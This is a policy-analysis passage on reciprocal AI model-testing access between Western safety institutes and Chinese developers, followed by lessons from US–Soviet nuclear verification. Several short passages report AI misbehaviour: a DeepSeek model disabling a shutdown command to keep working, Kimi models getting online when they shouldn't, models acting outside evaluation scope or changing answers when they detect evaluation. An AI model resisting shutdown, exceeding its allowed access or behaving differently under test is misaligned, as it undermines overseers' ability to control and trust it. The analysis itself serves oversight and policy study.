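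Beijing does not appear to have answered CAISI's figures directly. When the foreign ministry replied on 14 September to American calls to slow frontier development, its spokesman said that spreading threat narratives would only disrupt global AI governance. The Indian Express discussed the exchange in an interview with the analyst Poe Zhao. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. That is compatible with a lag of months, because the gap varies by test. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by three points on one of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks and by 39 on the hacking challenges.

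The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), however, declared in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that Chinese models no longer trail by a safe six months in cybersecurity. It relied on an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. A five-month lag would be notable if correct, because GLM-5.2 had scored far below Mythos Preview on similar tasks in July. But it is within AISI's range, so it supports the view that the gap in hacking is short and does not show that the gap has closed.

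*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the Chinese lag in areas other than hacking at three to twelve months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thinks that export controls and action against distillation could widen the Chinese lag to nine months. Four to eight months is a sensible working figure for late 2026, with the shorter end of that range applying to hacking. Washington may not act on that figure. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that American policy follows perceptions of a Chinese threat more than it follows these measurements.

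### What access would add

Testing before release is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one. If testers find a dangerous fault in a closed model after launch, the company can block requests that exploit it or withdraw the product. Nobody can recall published weights, and according to the House committee, anyone can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Western institutes now begin their full tests when the weights are published. *Red Lines* recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release, which would be very hard for an institute that took 22 days to evaluate GLM-5.2. With access two or three weeks earlier, the institute could nearly finish its evaluation by the release date.

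Closed models are a smaller gap in Western knowledge. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai each keep some of their models closed. Where foreigners can buy access, a Western institute can test the product as a customer, but outsiders can't remove the filters to see what the model does without them.

Western testers also know little about the safeguards Chinese companies apply to their own services. CAISI tested the DeepSeek and Z.ai models on its own servers, not through the companies' services, and warns that testing those services might give different results, above all on security and safeguards. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks in building attacks. That result holds for anyone who downloads the model, but Z.ai may filter out some of those requests on its own service. An institute could learn part of this through an ordinary account, but it would need Z.ai's agreement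 to make a determined attempt to break the safeguards, because the company could otherwise quickly close the account.

Training information would settle disputes that tests of the finished model cannot. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 was good at general work and poor at attacks because Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers, from which Anthropic's filters had removed most hacking content. Moonshot's records would show whether this is true. But Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has publicly accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, so it has a strong reason to withhold them, and officials shouldn't expect to get much training information.

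Internal records of incidents may be the most useful thing China could offer, because a short test by visitors could easily miss rare behaviour. American security companies have said that Moonshot's Kimi models found ways to get online when they shouldn't have, and outsiders learned of the Tencent agents only by spotting their traffic. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that Chinese laboratories were "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation".

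Chinese AI companies rarely publish even ordinary safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose findings Reuters reported, examined 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published, model-specific safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and the companies had published results by launch day for only nine. SemiAnalysis stresses that the companies may well have run tests they did not publish. Fangcun AI, a testing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, supports that reading. It found a recent lightweight DeepSeek model clearly safer than earlier ones, although the model sometimes disabled a shutdown command to keep working. Fangcun's chief executive, Xiaojian Li, told AFP that DeepSeek was putting much more effort into safety than it announced. A Western negotiator could therefore ask for unpublished test results first,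 since the companies probably have them and sharing them would not expose model weights.

### What Chinese regulators can demand

China's binding rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao explains in the Indian Express interview that some of these companies must complete a security assessment and file with the regulator before launch. Regulators can also inspect the training data, how workers labelled it and the algorithms. The Chinese state therefore has the legal power to examine its own developers' work, and can do so more easily than the British or US government can.

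The technical committee TC260 added to this on 14 September with version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework lists models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or break out of a test environment, and it advises developers to check safety during training. UK AISI staff would recognise these risks, and the list gives the two sides a shared vocabulary for a level 1 exchange. But the framework is only guidance, and it gives independent evaluators no right to enter a laboratory or follow a model through training.

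The binding rules don't give Beijing a ready-made way to admit foreigners either. They empower Chinese regulators to inspect for Chinese purposes, and they don't cover a visitor from CAISI. They also leave a gap that matters to Western testers. A company that publishes weights without running a public service may not clearly count as a service provider, so the regulator might not have examined the model beforehand. Officials should ask the Chinese side whether it has assessed the particular model on offer, and whether it could share the assessment or a summary.

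Beijing could probably instruct a developer to grant access, whereas Washington has to persuade one. That makes a Chinese promise of access easier to keep, but it also lets the ministry choose which company takes part and which model the visiting evaluators see.

### Signs of willingness and refusal

Most of the recent signals from Beijing point towards tighter control. In the summer of 2026 the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times and based on unnamed sources. The talks covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones. One source said that officials had also raised the possibility of making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under national security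 law. Chinese engineers who heard of this would be hesitant to help a British team.

In October Beijing put some of this into a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of restricted exports. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the draft would restrict core technology, including weights and source code, for models that used "important data" in training and have at least 2 trillion parameters, which would include Kimi K3, or that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Running such a model on servers abroad would count as an export. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and exports of open-source technology could get automatic licences.

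AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft does not cover access through an API, so testers could still use one. A British team could send questions to an unreleased model on a server in Hangzhou without the company needing an export licence, but the company would need one to install a covered closed model in UK AISI's sealed laboratory. With API access, the Chinese host would see every question. A Western institute would not want to send its hazardous biology or weapons questions this way, which limits what it could learn at level 5.

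While the draft was out for comment, companies already had to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, and to register any already under way (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). Registration has not stopped releases. Within a week of the announcement, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). Beijing seems to care more about knowing what leaves the country, and being able to stop it, than about ending open release.

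There is also some willingness, mostly among scholars. Liu Chong, who works at the think tank of the Ministry of State Security, has said that neither side need share its model weights. This has some significance coming from that institution, because it drops the demand that would most alarm both governments while still allowing tests through a supervised connection. However, it is a researcher's view, and no ministry has adopted it. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the British research organisation GovAI, told AFP that binding agreements between governments would be difficult to reach soon and that technical researchers on the two sides were more likely to make progress by comparing evaluations. This corresponds to level 1, perhaps with some of level 2.

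### What each side would give and get

The table shows what would pass in each direction if both sides granted access on matching terms.

| Level | What the Western side would give China | What China would give in return | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange of methods | Test designs, scoring rules and some experience of running tests | Its own test designs, risk categories and unpublished safety results | Roughly even |
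| 2. Open-weight models | Code, logs and elicitation skill | Code, logs, Chinese-language grading and advice on getting the best from Chinese models | Fairly even if attack methods stay out |
| 3. Released closed models | Approved accounts for products that China cannot officially buy | Approved accounts for Chinese products, with permission to attack their safeguards | Roughly even, with small stakes |
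| 4. Pre-release, safeguards on | An early view of the world's most capable models | An early view of models some 4–8 months behind, before a release that nobody can reverse | Uneven, in China's favour |
| 5. Pre-release, safeguards off | The full hazardous ability of the frontier | Little for open models, which anyone can modify after release; more for closed ones | Very uneven, in China's favour |

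Matching terms at Level 4 could be based on launch date or on ability. If each side opens its next model four weeks before launch, Chinese testers learn something about the frontier that they could not otherwise know, while Western testers see abilities that American models had already shown half a year before. Matching by ability would instead pair an unreleased Chinese model with an equally capable American one that had been on sale for months, which Chinese testers could already use through an ordinary account.

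The second version is fair by one reasonable measure, but Beijing would probably reject it because foreigners would examine China's unreleased models while Chinese testers examined only products already on the market. To make up the difference, an official could offer to have a Western institute test a Chinese model shortly before its open release and give the developer all its findings in time to fix problems. Developers that give UK AISI access to their models already get this, and the arrangement would involve no American companies or secrets. The Chinese company would get skilled testing free, and the West would get advance warning of a release that could not be reversed.

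The balance would change if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, which the October draft could encourage despite its exemptions. Western institutes would lose the free access that makes reciprocity worth so little to them today, and Beijing could offer access to Chinese models in exchange. Level 4 would then be less uneven, though some imbalance would remain while the lag lasted. The Chinese side is likely to see this too.

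### How reciprocity could fail

If the two sides agree on matching access, the Chinese side could honour the agreement only in form. The simplest way would be to offer a model that the developer has trained with unusual care, or one that matters little to its business, and withhold its strongest system. Testers could notice this by comparing the model with the company's public releases. If Z.ai offered a model that scored below GLM-5.2 on tasks the testers had already run, it would not be offering its most capable model. A written agreement can prevent some of this by describing the model in advance, for instance as the company's next flagship release, and by letting the visiting testers choose from a list.

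A withheld version is harder to detect. AFP reports that some Chinese companies are deliberately reducing their models' hacking abilities. That may be responsible for a public model, but a company could show visitors the weaker version and keep the stronger one for itself or its government. American companies also make versions with different protections, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Chinese negotiators would have the same worry. Repeating the test after release can catch a company that shows testers a tamer model than the one it later publishes, but it can't reveal a version that never leaves the company.

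The repeat test needs enough tasks to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose the model solved 40% of the tasks before release and 55% afterwards, and each task is an independent pass or fail. With 200 tasks, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in 400 times, so the testers could fairly ask what had changed. With 41 tasks, the number in the Kimi K3 benchmark, it would do so about once in six times, which is too often to justify an accusation. Li also warns that advanced AI can tell when it is being evaluated and change its answers, which might cause a difference between the two tests even if nobody at the company was at fault.

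Delay would be the easiest failure to excuse. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, so if a permit had arrived two weeks late, the weights would have been public before testing began. The Chinese side could blame export registration, a security assessment or a staff member's travel approval, any of which might be the real reason. Officials can look for evidence of deliberate delay by recording when they requested access, when it worked and when the model came out, and comparing the wait with the time the same office takes to clear Chinese companies for release. One late permit proves little, but a third in a row would justify suspending the matching access on the Western side.

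Beijing will keep a similar record of refusals by American developers and any new licensing letter from the Commerce Department. To avoid giving China grounds for complaint, Western officials should get the developer's signature and any required licence before they offer an exchange. They should then schedule the two visits close together and start with a small test by each side, so that neither has given much if the other fails to deliver.

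## Counting the cost of leaving China out

If Beijing and the Western governments never agree on matching terms, the British and American institutes will keep testing without China. Supporters of Chinese participation argue that this has drawbacks too, even if every test goes well.

They argue that a testing body will lack legitimacy if it judges everyone's models but leaves out one of the two leading producers. It will look partisan, and governments and companies that see it that way will discount its findings on Chinese models. Countries in neither camp will then turn to rival bodies in which China has a seat, leaving governments with two sets of test results that they cannot compare.

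### Three meanings of legitimacy

A testing body is representative if the countries whose people use the models have a say in its work. It is credible if governments and developers believe its results and act on them, and effective if its work makes serious harm less likely. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf drew a similar distinction for the European Union, between legitimacy from taking part and legitimacy from good results.

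A body can test AI models without representing everyone its work affects. When UK AISI found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's products and the company changed them, Brazilian users became a little safer, although Brazil had no say in the tests. The United Nations represents its member countries but does no testing. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and review existing research. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) call it the first meeting of all UN members dedicated to the subject in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of accounts by four China specialists for the Asia Society.

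Credibility also depends on the audience. A finding co-signed by CAICT might persuade a ministry in Jakarta but be less credible to the House committees in Washington that regard Chinese models as a security threat. Admitting Chinese testers to pre-release tests could make testing more representative but less effective if developers responded by withholding models.

### Whether today's tests look partisan

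The Network does not judge everyone, unlike the regime described in the argument's first step. The Network's guidance is not binding, and the models it has named in its exercises are American and French. The public findings on Chinese models come from CAISI and UK AISI, acting as national bodies, and they would continue that work even if China joined the Network. There is also no publicly known case of the Network turning down an application from Beijing, so "exclusion" may be too strong a word.

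The argument would be stronger if governments began to rely on the Network's methods, for example by buying only models that had passed a test based on them. Chinese companies would then be subject to standards that no Chinese institute had helped write.

The fullest version of the complaint is in a November 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, a forum that the CAC organises. Zeng Yi, the director of Beijing-AISI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report, with contributions from about 40 experts. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, they observed that only a small group of countries takes part in cross-border safety tests of frontier models. They proposed a UN-centred structure with shared evaluation tools and testing platforms to support early warnings, and emergency protocols that would let developers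 suspend an experiment or halt a model's deployment.

Their testing proposal fits levels 1 and 2, and nothing in the newsletter's summary suggests that they asked for access to any company's unreleased model. The report has a Cambridge co-author, so it is hard to dismiss as Beijing's position, but it is equally hard to treat as a commitment by Beijing. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not discuss AI safety.

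Chinese officials do complain about closed groupings, but their complaints are usually about trade and technology controls, and a seat in the Network would not resolve them. In November 2026 ten countries signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains under Pax Silica, a US-led initiative. VOA reported that a foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings. In July Xi had warned against stretching the concept of national security, which *Waico*, an opinion article in Singapore's Business Times, took as a rebuke to American policy. A Chinese research institute quoted in *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* likewise criticised export controls and "exclusive small-multilateral mechanisms".

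### Whether anyone discounts the results

No third government is publicly known to have rejected a British or American finding on a Chinese model because of which country produced it. Foreign customers are still buying the models. Graylin and colleagues report that a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from abroad, although CAISI has repeatedly warned about weak safeguards. These buyers may distrust CAISI, but they may also just want a cheap model or may never have read its reports.

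The best check on the credibility of CAISI, an American government centre, comes from CAICT, a Chinese ministry's think tank. In November 2025 CAICT published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Non-experts could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and the models refused fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to trick them. CAICT and CAISI used different tests, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But both found that Chinese open models were easy to misuse for hacking, so an official in Nairobi who suspects the Americans of bias can check that finding against the Chinese results.

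Such confirmation has limits. CAICT itself noted that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT is unlikely to confirm CAISI's finding that a Chinese model repeats Communist Party talking points. Findings on hacking are the least open to accusations of bias, because outsiders can repeat many of them.

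Leaving China out matters more when a Chinese company has to act on a finding. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, alongside Google's Gemini, among the models that acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations in 2026. A Western institute can discover such behaviour, but only Moonshot can change how it trains its next model, and only Chinese regulators can make it do so. Those regulators would probably get a report sooner, and be less suspicious of it, if a Chinese institute had helped to write it. This is a reasonable guess, as there is no public evidence yet on how Chinese developers respond to Western reports. It is still the best reason for Chinese participation at level 2, and it concerns effectiveness more than fairness.

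### Where other countries have gone

Supporters of the argument have in mind a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more soon followed, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), citing a briefing by China's foreign ministry, reports that by November the ministry counted 38 founding members and China's legislature had ratified the agreement. No member of the G7 or the EU has joined.

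SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that WAICO's members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. A rough count from national figures puts their population at about 3.3 billion, closer to 40% of the world total, including 1.4 billion in China. The Network's members, including all 27 EU states, have about 1.2 billion people. WAICO therefore represents more people, although SESEC notes that most of its members have limited technological capabilities.

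| Body | Who has a say | What it produces | Tests of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Ten members, without China | Joint exercises and guidance | Yes |
| WAICO | 38 states, without the United States | Training, industrial cooperation and common standards, according to its plans | None announced |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Reviews of existing research | No |
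| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discussion between governments | No |

WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can also set up working groups and admit observers. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards among WAICO's functions. Kazakhstan's government expects WAICO to develop common approaches to governance, standards and safe development, for civilian purposes only, according to the Russian site Mail.ru. But WAICO's announced priorities are building AI capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN's work. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iranian officials proposed an AI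 ethics department at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing. Nothing public suggests that WAICO plans to test models, though its Council could create a working group to do so, and a mandate to harmonise standards could grow to include evaluation methods.

Kenya appears to belong to both the Network and WAICO. SESEC's list of WAICO members includes Kenya, and it has ten African signatories, the same number given in The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Kenyan testers took part in the Network's multilingual and agent exercises, and there are no reports that Kenya has left the Network since signing in Shanghai. According to Xinhua, WAICO membership doesn't affect a country's cooperation with third parties, so Kenya didn't need to choose between the two.

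Kenya probably also wants different things from the two bodies. *South-South AI Collaboration* (Sharma and Munga, 2026) describes governments from Nairobi to Jakarta as treating AI less as a frontier technology than as a practical tool for development and public services. Xi has promised 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries, and the Network offers nothing comparable. Submissions to the UN dialogue were similarly divided, with most non-government groups ranking safety first and governments giving priority to capacity building.

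Singapore is in the Network but not on the WAICO list, although seven of ASEAN's eleven members have joined. In November it sided with Washington on supply chains by signing the Pax Silica declaration, which commits it to work with the United States against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. But it has kept its scientific contacts with China. Its institute has run attack tests with BAAI, and in 2025 Nanyang Technological University held a workshop on AI and cybersecurity with Concordia AI and the University of California, Berkeley. A Network member with contacts on both sides could repeat a disputed test of a Chinese model, and its result might be harder to call partisan than one from CAISI.

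Beijing has also courted the Network's larger members. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, publicly invited the United States to join WAICO before the Shenzhen summit, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. Zerkalo.az, an Azerbaijani outlet citing the Brussels news site Rapporteur, reports a similar offer to the European Commission. Neither the United States nor the EU, which has already joined Pax Silica, is known to have accepted.

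These invitations weaken one criticism of WAICO, that it too lacks a leading producer of AI models, because Beijing can answer that the Americans chose to stay out. But if a body without China can't judge Chinese models fairly, a WAICO testing group without the United States couldn't judge American models fairly either.

### Whether the Chinese-led bodies would exist anyway

The dates suggest that China would have built its own institutions even if the Network had included it. Xi announced his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, thirteen months before the Network launched and two weeks before Chinese officials attended the Bletchley summit. SESEC traces WAICO to that initiative, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of it, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China has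 also founded a World Data Organization in Beijing, in a field where the Network plays no part.

Beijing appears to have other motives too. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in India's World, thinks Beijing wants to show leadership while Washington withdraws from negotiations on AI norms, and hopes to win support in the Global South for its state-centred view of technology. Beijing's account, in CGTN (2026), emphasises multilateralism and help for developing countries. Beijing would have had all these motives even with a seat in the Network.

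Broader exclusion probably did contribute to China's decision to propose WAICO. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, after nearly three years of American controls on advanced chips, and warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. Chinese contacts told Graylin that export controls and blacklists were now their main grievance, and a seat in a testing network would not have given China chips.

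CnAISDA, which exists mainly to represent China abroad, is a more likely result of China's absence from the Network, because it appeared three months after the Network launched.

China's absence could still affect what the Chinese-led bodies do next. At the Shanghai conference in July, several people supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and possibly linked to the UN, without Graylin raising the idea. Graylin considered this the most concrete opening he encountered. If Chinese specialists have nowhere to work on such a standard with the Network's members, they may write one with WAICO's members. Graylin thinks WAICO's founders intend it as a competitor but that its actual programme complements the UN's, and he recommends observer status and technical participation in evaluation standards rather than a boycott.

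### What the smaller group gains, and what it gives up

A small group can move faster. UK AISI and CAISI published a first assessment of Kimi K3 within days of its launch, whereas WAICO took a year to go from proposal to signature and was still settling its leadership after that. Speed matters a lot when a model with new hacking abilities is about to become public, but a comparison of safeguards in Mandarin can wait a few months for another partner.

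Opponents also say a small group is more rigorous, but this is less certain. The Network's members corrected their mathematics score by sharing code and logs, and a Chinese institute that shared fully could also catch mistakes. However, China's secrecy and data laws might prevent it from sharing fully.

Membership could also lend credit to practices that other members reject. People close to China's regulators told Graylin that Chinese officials understand "safety" mainly as information security and content control. A Chinese institute might present a test of political obedience as meeting Network standards, and governments that censor their own internet could copy it. Graylin acknowledges the danger that cooperation would legitimize such norms, but argues that an arrangement should be judged by whether it improves on the present situation, whatever Beijing's motives. That argument works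 for a narrow exercise on cyberattacks or chemical misuse, which involves no political content. It is weaker for general membership, which would lend credit to everything an institute does. Officials can limit the danger by admitting a Chinese partner only to named exercises and barring anyone from describing participation as approval.

Opponents can fairly add that China already has a say where no secrets are at stake. The International AI Safety Report reviews published research. Britain commissioned it after the Bletchley summit, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Zeng Yi represented China on the advisory panel for its first full edition in January 2025, alongside nominees from about 30 countries. G20 innovation ministers, including China's, agreed a statement on emerging technologies in September 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI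 empire for the global south* (2026).

Including China in a review of research answers the charge that Western governments shut it out of everything. But such a review can't settle whether a disputed score is correct, and writing one gives no practice in checking each other's measurements, which governments would need if they ever had to verify an agreement on AI. A shared test of an open-weight model would provide some of that practice without exposing much more than the review does.

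### Signs that exclusion is costing something

The table lists events that would support the legitimacy argument, along with other explanations an official should rule out.

| Event | Other explanation | Public record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A third government refuses to act on a British or American finding about a Chinese model because of who the testers were | It wants to keep using a cheap model | None known |
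| WAICO sets up a testing group whose methods conflict with the Network's | It would have done so with China in the Network | None announced |
| Kenya or another Network member stops joining exercises and tests with China instead | It lacks staff or money | None known |
| Chinese developers fix faults that Chinese institutes report and ignore similar ones from Western institutes | The Chinese reports came earlier or gave more detail | No published comparison |

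A government's absence from an exercise is weak evidence by itself, since the United States missed both the multilingual and the agent exercises while remaining a member. A change in how a government uses test results would be stronger evidence. For example, Malaysia might accept WAICO certificates for Chinese models but refuse to consider a CAISI report on the same models.

An official who doesn't want to wait for such events could measure the discount directly. Researchers in a country with ties to both sides could give officials from several ministries the same report on an open Chinese model, telling half that CAISI wrote it and half that CAISI and CAICT wrote it together. They would ask each official whether the findings would change a purchasing decision, then explain the deception afterwards. Suppose 40% of the first group and 60% of the second said yes. With 50 officials in each group,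 a gap that large would occur by chance in about one in twenty such studies, so the result would only suggest that joint authorship matters. With 100 in each, it would occur by chance in about one in 200, and Western governments would have good reason to seek a Chinese partner for their next test of an open model. If the two groups answered alike, the case for inviting one would rest on what Chinese testers could find or persuade their own developers to fix.

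## Learning from joint nuclear measurements between rivals

Some supporters of Chinese participation care more about the practice a mixed team would get than about what it would find. If Washington and Beijing ever agree to limit AI, each will want to check that the other is complying. Testers who have already compared results will know each other's methods, instruments and people, so the checks should be quicker to set up and easier to believe. These supporters therefore want the two governments to build habits of verification before they need them.

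The usual precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as cooperation between bitter rivals that helped advance arms control. It did help, but it served a treaty that the two governments had signed fourteen years earlier.

### The dispute over 150 kilotons

In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. It banned underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it until 1990, though both said they were observing it.

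Each side expected to check the other mainly with seismometers outside the other's territory. An analyst measures the size of the ground waves, expresses it as a magnitude *m*, and finds the yield *q* in kilotons from the formula *m* = *A* + *B* log *q*. The constants *A* and *B* come from earlier explosions of known yield, which for the Americans were their own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. But the hot rock under Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the old, cold rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb registers a higher magnitude in Kazakhstan. The Americans had seen this problem in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons.

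van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe what happened next. In 1977 a US Air Force scientific panel agreed that the formula needed a correction for Soviet tests, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, so that nobody would underestimate a Soviet bomb. Some Soviet tests near the limit therefore seemed to exceed it, and from 1981 to 1990 American administrations repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

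The administrations also misread the margin of error. American seismic estimates were officially accurate to a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test would be measured at 150 or less under one time in forty, and a country that repeatedly exceeded the limit would need that luck each time. Even at 200 kilotons, five tests would all appear legal less than once in 2,000 attempts. Using several kinds of seismic wave would also have narrowed the error. If three methods each have a factor-of-two error and the errors are independent, combining them reduces the factor to 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5.

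The Reagan administration wanted a different instrument, CORRTEX. A crew lowers an electrical cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. A recorder on the surface measures how fast the cable shortens, which gives the speed of the shock wave through the rock and therefore the yield. Moscow preferred seismic measurement and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*, had objected that such close access might let the Americans spy on its weapons.

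### The two explosions of 1988

At the Washington summit of December 1987, the Reagan and Gorbachev governments settled the argument over instruments by agreeing to try them. Each side could measure one or two explosions of 100 to 150 kilotons at the other's test site. Delegations inspected the sites in January 1988, aircraft carried in the equipment, and the foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow in May.

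The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each side measured both with its own shock-wave gauges, according to *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban*, a paper from that autumn. In a statement on the day of the Nevada test, the White House said it hoped the exercise would give Moscow the information needed to accept routine American use of CORRTEX, so it was not presenting the exercise as a neutral comparison (Reagan Library, 1988).

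The gauges measured how fast a shock wave moved through rock, so the hosts never had to open the warhead or take it out of its closed canister. But they did have to disclose a good deal about the canister and its surroundings, because the visitors could get an accurate yield estimate only by checking the geometry. Near the 150-kiloton limit, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons, and placing the bomb at one end of its canister can change the apparent yield three- or fourfold.

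The Nevada results embarrassed the Americans. *The Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had put the explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, while distant Soviet seismometers had put it at 140. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the story under the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". The American negotiator insisted that the yield was clearly below the limit, and he may well have been right, because CORRTEX's claimed margin of error was 30%. A reading of 155 could therefore come from any yield between about 119 and 202 kilotons. The administration was now asking for the benefit of the doubt that it had refused Soviet tests for years.

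### The treaty step that followed

The experiment led to a new verification protocol, which the two presidents signed in June 1990. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could use shock-wave gauges or seismic measurement. Above 35 kilotons it could inspect the site. The protocol regulated the equipment closely:

- The host drilled the second hole, 11 metres from the bomb's hole, with the visitors' own cables going into it under the host's observation.
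- The visitors could install no more than six sensing cables, and both sides could measure where they lay.
- At least ten days before installing the cables, the visitors had to describe their recording format and the program for reading the data.
- The visitors could take rock samples home, and they gave the host a copy of their survey data.
- The host could not put the bomb in place until the visitors had finished their measurements.

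The US Senate consented to ratification without a dissenting vote on 25 September 1990, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the scientists with the confidence-building steps that made ratification possible, and says both Russians and Americans date their laboratories' cooperation from the experiment. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the experiment's main result was contact with American physicists, more than any procedure.

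van der Vink and Paine are much less impressed. They argue that the verification dispute was largely spurious, and that the Reagan and Bush administrations used it to put off a complete test ban. CORRTEX needs a hole next to a bomb whose position everybody knows, so it cannot detect a secret test. It therefore suited a treaty that allowed testing and was useless for one that banned it. A 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had also concluded that well-calibrated seismic measurement would be about as accurate. Later evidence supported the study, though it came from only four Soviet explosions, whose published yields agreed with seismic readings from Norway to within 30%.

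The dates also support their argument. The last Soviet test was on 24 October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force, so the United States never used its hard-won right to lay cables at a Soviet test. The experiment removed an obstacle to ratification and started useful relationships, but it is weaker evidence that the measurements themselves made either country safer.

### Weapon locks and laboratory exchanges

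Rivals have also shared nuclear safety ideas without measuring anything together. In the early 1960s the United States gave Moscow basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides gained from preventing an accidental explosion, and that the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything about the weapons. For the same reasons, they think governments could share some AI safety techniques, such as a reliable way to stop a system from copying itself without human approval. Such sharing requires a briefing but no access to a model.

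The Russian exchanges of the 1990s went much further. In February 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union broke up, the directors of the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories visited their counterparts in Russia's closed weapons cities. The urgent problem was that Russia kept plutonium and highly enriched uranium in poorly guarded buildings, with paper inventories and unpaid staff. American laboratories helped install fences, cameras and radiation detectors at gates, and set up computerised inventories. Congress's auditors reported that by early 2001, 115 buildings had complete or partial systems, covering 192 of the 603 tonnes of weapons-usable material held outside weapons. The Energy Department expected the programme to cost $2.2 billion and finish in 2020. Russian secrecy still kept the Americans out of roughly a hundred buildings, and Russia ended most of the work at the end of 2014.

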